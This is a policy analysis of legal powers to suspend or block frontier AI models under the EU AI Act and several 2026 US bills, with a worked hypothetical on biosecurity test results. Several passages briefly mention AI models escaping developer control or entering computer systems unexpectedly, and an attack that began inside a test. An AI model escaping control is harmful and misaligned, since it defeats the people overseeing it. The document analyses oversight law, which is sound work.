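Under the AI Act, the Commission can act on a breach or on predicted danger. If a developer's documents do not show whether it is obeying the law, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's department for these models, evaluate the model to find out. The AI Office can also investigate a powerful model for systemic risk when nobody suspects a breach. Systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" damage to public health or safety that could spread widely, so an investigation does not require an incident. An official panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by reporting a concrete, identifiable risk. The AI Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it.

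Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask a developer to comply with certain duties, to adopt safeguards if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal is subject only to the general condition that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A developer could argue that withdrawal requires at least as much evidence as safeguards because it is harsher, and the EU principle of proportionality supports that argument.

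The clause about compliance covers only the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in Europe. It omits Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but to require particular safeguards it may also have to show danger.

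Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one of these requests, or that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in revenue could owe $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

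The Commission has to supply the evidence for a "serious and substantiated concern", but the phrase does not seem to require proof that harm is likely. It resembles the standard in the virginiamycin case, where officials needed scientific support but not conclusive evidence. An EU court will probably not define the phrase for years.

A developer can also end the matter by offering commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission may make binding. A formal decision would give officials a fixed text to hold the company to, whereas the promises Anthropic made to Commerce in June were mostly vague.

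The Commission got these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, sought to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software but did not change the August date for general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for the Commission to finish a contested case. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. The AI Act sets no deadline for a decision about a general-purpose model. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though it can skip this step in an emergency.

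### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory promises to assess systemic risks, report the results to the AI Office and go ahead with a model only if it judges those risks acceptable. Breaking the Code is not itself an offense, but a company that does not follow it must prove in another way that it meets its legal duties. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

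CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. The EU fits that description only partly. A developer that follows its own framework and the Code perfectly has a good defense against a charge of breach, but the Commission can still investigate its model for systemic risk and ask for more safeguards.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

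Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

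The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a quick administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

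Many complaints about the June order against Anthropic, such as the lack of an explanation or a clear way to get it lifted, would not apply to an order like this.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the same scale as in SB 53. Under a literal reading, the risk must exist now or soon, but the harm could be years away. A judge might reject that reading because it makes "imminent" almost meaningless. Congress could remove the doubt by stating whether the harm itself must be near, or only the ability to cause it.

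Independent verification organizations, which are private evaluators licensed by Commerce, would provide much of the evidence. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The evaluator would assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. This test is close to the rule p × H × e > C. A weak plan could fail it even if the developer followed the plan perfectly. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.

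The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that officials could raise but not lower. Unless Congress changed the definition, the Secretary might be unable to halt a very capable model that fell below the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it.

Emergency orders would also become the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer send an export-control letter for that purpose, though it could probably still send one for another, such as keeping a model from foreign military intelligence, the risk Lutnick cited in June.

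*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards, and note that Obernolte has not formally joined it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the July bill in November.

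### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create licensing in the strict sense, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The developer would have to wait even if no official had found a danger, so in practice it would bear much of the burden of proof, as a drug company does. Schiff would have independent organizations do the checking. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

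An approval rule depends heavily on the people who run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about another proposal, under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would decide whether a model could be released. The rule would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. If CAISI fell behind, it would have to delay harmless models or approve some it had barely studied. The paper also suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

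Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

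The draft would also let the Secretary halt models in an emergency. Jacobs says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the sponsors promise due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Secretary would get the power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, he could stop a model without most of the standards and evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision.

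The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities, or the resources they put into developing them, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would not have to show that any particular model was dangerous. The argument for such limits is that capabilities could otherwise grow faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards. But the limits would be hard to write because different measures of capability can rank the same models differently, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3.

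### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated its own bill among lawmakers in the autumn, and Politico published the text on 16 October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, under the bill the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The figures match those in California's SB 53. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

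Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically assess laboratories and their models. Developers could pay them directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that identified an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce. Even if Commerce agreed, it would need a federal judge in Washington to order a suspension. No other federal agency or official could halt the model independently.

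Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic replied that its proposal gives the government "the ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. That is true, but it doesn't address how hard the power would be to use.

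Hashim is probably right about speed. In June Commerce took two models offline within hours, and under Anthropic's draft it would first have needed a judge. But Commerce's current power rests on a doubtful reading of export law, and a court might strike it down the next time a company sues. A slower power with a clear legal basis could be more useful in a long dispute. The draft's main weakness is that it requires the danger to be imminent and also bars anyone else from acting. If a judge found the danger serious but not imminent, no federal body could halt the model on its own authority.

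Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. It included risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, safety thresholds to meet before continuing, and government authority to block unsafe models. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar responded that slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

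### Narrower proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a developer reported an incident. Developers would have 15 days to report, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day.

According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

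Another House bill would have the National Security Agency review whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Each review would take 30 days and could be extended once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had discussed a general duty of care for AI companies, together with a federal power to block unsafe models.

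### The White House deadline for auditors

While Congress debates, the administration is relying on a voluntary agreement. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September that included internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has since set dates. (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported Clayton's appointment.)

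After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said US tech companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). By the same date, the companies are to publish a plan and timetable for technical controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

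It will be easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but it is less clear what happens if it has not. The accord is voluntary, so the government would need another law to impose a penalty. The FTC could bring a deception case if the company had falsely told customers that it had an auditor. The commitment to hire an auditor also does not give the auditor power to stop the release of a model it finds dangerous. Officials who have that power may still find the audits useful, if the auditors are free to show them the results.

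### The powers compared

The table shows who could stop a model under each rule. For MONITOR and SAFE, the burden of proof is inferred from how the power would work.

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Who must prove the case | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Breach, or serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | European Commission | Commission | No fixed deadline | EU courts |
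| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Secretary | Immediate if urgent; orders last 45 or 90 days | Administrative hearing, then federal courts |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Federal regulator | In effect, the developer | Model waits for approval | Federal courts, under general rules unless the bill sets its own |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Developer for standards, Secretary for emergencies | Emergency power almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | Federal courts, under general rules unless the bill sets its own |
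| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable and imminent danger above the casualty or damage threshold | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce | Evaluator reports within 72 hours, then the court decides | Higher federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reported incident outside testing | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Developer reports within 15 days | Federal courts, under general rules unless the bill sets its own |

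### One worrying test result

Suppose a large developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In a laboratory trial, novices who use the model complete 40 percent of the steps needed to grow a dangerous virus, compared with 15 percent for novices who have only the internet. The developer's safety plan requires filters and stronger security once a model reaches this level, and the company has added both. It has also published everything the law requires. Nobody has misused the model, which the company will release in a week.

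Under current U.S. law, California's attorney general would have no case under SB 53, because the developer has followed its plan. The Commerce Department could send an export-control letter the same day if it were willing to defend its legal theory in court, and it would not have to publish a standard that the model had failed.

The European Commission could ask for the trial data, evaluate the model and, if its concern proved serious and substantiated, request better filters or withdrawal from the EU market. It could do this even if the developer were compliant. But the Commission would be unlikely to finish within a week, so Europeans would probably be using the model before the Commission decided. The model would also stay on sale outside the EU.

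The MONITOR Act would stop the release unless the developer satisfied the reviewers that its filters reduce the risk enough. A gap of 25 percentage points between the two groups would be an obvious reason for the reviewers to hesitate.

Under the SAFE AI draft, the Secretary's power to stop the model would depend on the date. Once the whole system was running, government evaluators would have seen the trial results before the company used the model internally, and the Secretary could block the release if the model did not meet the federal standard. In the first 18 months, the Secretary would have little besides the emergency power, which requires an "immediate" danger, and a model with working filters and no record of misuse might not pose one.

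Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome would depend on how strong the evaluator thought the filters were. If it thought them strong, it would have no reason to refer the case. If it found that ordinary users could get around them, it could call the risk imminent, and the Secretary could issue a provisional order before the release date. The developer would then argue that no attack is expected, but it might lose under the literal definition of "imminent" because the ability to help an attacker already exists.

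Anthropic's draft would most likely leave the model on sale. Commerce would have to convince a judge that the model posed an imminent danger of mass casualties, and a trial with novices does not show that anyone plans to use it. Homeland Security could not act under the AI Kill Switch Act until an incident occurred.

The developer's good behavior makes little difference under most of these rules, but it matters a great deal under SB 53, so a state that can act only on a breach could not stop this release.

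### Due process

The US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first. Courts make exceptions for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city officials seize poultry they considered rotten without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards if the officials were wrong.

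*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) is more recent and closer to an AI suspension. The Court upheld a law that let regulators suspend an indicted bank official without a prior hearing and take up to 90 days to decide whether to continue the suspension. It gave weight to the indictment because an independent grand jury had already found reason to suspect the official. A referral from an outside evaluator could serve a similar purpose under the FRONTIER Act. If the Secretary acted without one, a judge would have more reason to ask for a hearing within days, since a developer can lose many of its customers in 45 days.

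### Free speech and prior approval

If publishing a model counts as speech, an approval rule would also be a prior restraint, a ban on speaking without permission. American courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court if it wants to stop a film, and prove there that the film is not protected speech. Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting these requirements because Commerce would have to go to a judge. The MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable to a challenge on these grounds.

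It is unclear whether *Freedman* applies to AI models. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licenses for encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code can be protected speech, but the full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case and never issued another. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does. Developers would find it harder to claim protection for a model's weights, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of weights. A model's answers look more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

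The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling in January 2025 helps the government. The Court upheld a law banning the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. It assumed that the law affected speech, but one of the law's aims, protecting Americans' data from China, was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. The Court also deferred to Congress's predictions about national security. A rule about whether a model can help make a virus would probably have a similar advantage, unlike one that let officials consider a model's political opinions.

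Industry groups are already hinting at lawsuits. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March that a rule "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

### Political misuse

A government could use a safety power to punish a company it dislikes, and some people suspect this happened with the June order. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI draft would give the decision to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Written findings, fixed expiry dates and a quick hearing would make abuse harder, since the Secretary would have to give a judge a reason that fits the evidence. A published standard would help more, because a company could show that a rival's model had the same test results and stayed on sale.

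Officials could also misuse the power by leaving a friendly company alone. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), written before the June order, objected that a review process designed with the companies under review would not be independent. President Trump has put a different kind of pressure on the European Commission by threatening tariffs on countries whose technology rules he considers unfair to American firms.

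Judges can do much less about inaction than about an unjustified order. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally defer to an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary used the emergency power. Trahan's summary mentions no duty for the Secretary to explain a decision not to act on an evaluator's referral. Congress could easily add one, and would then learn that the Secretary had ignored a warning before the harm occurred rather than after.
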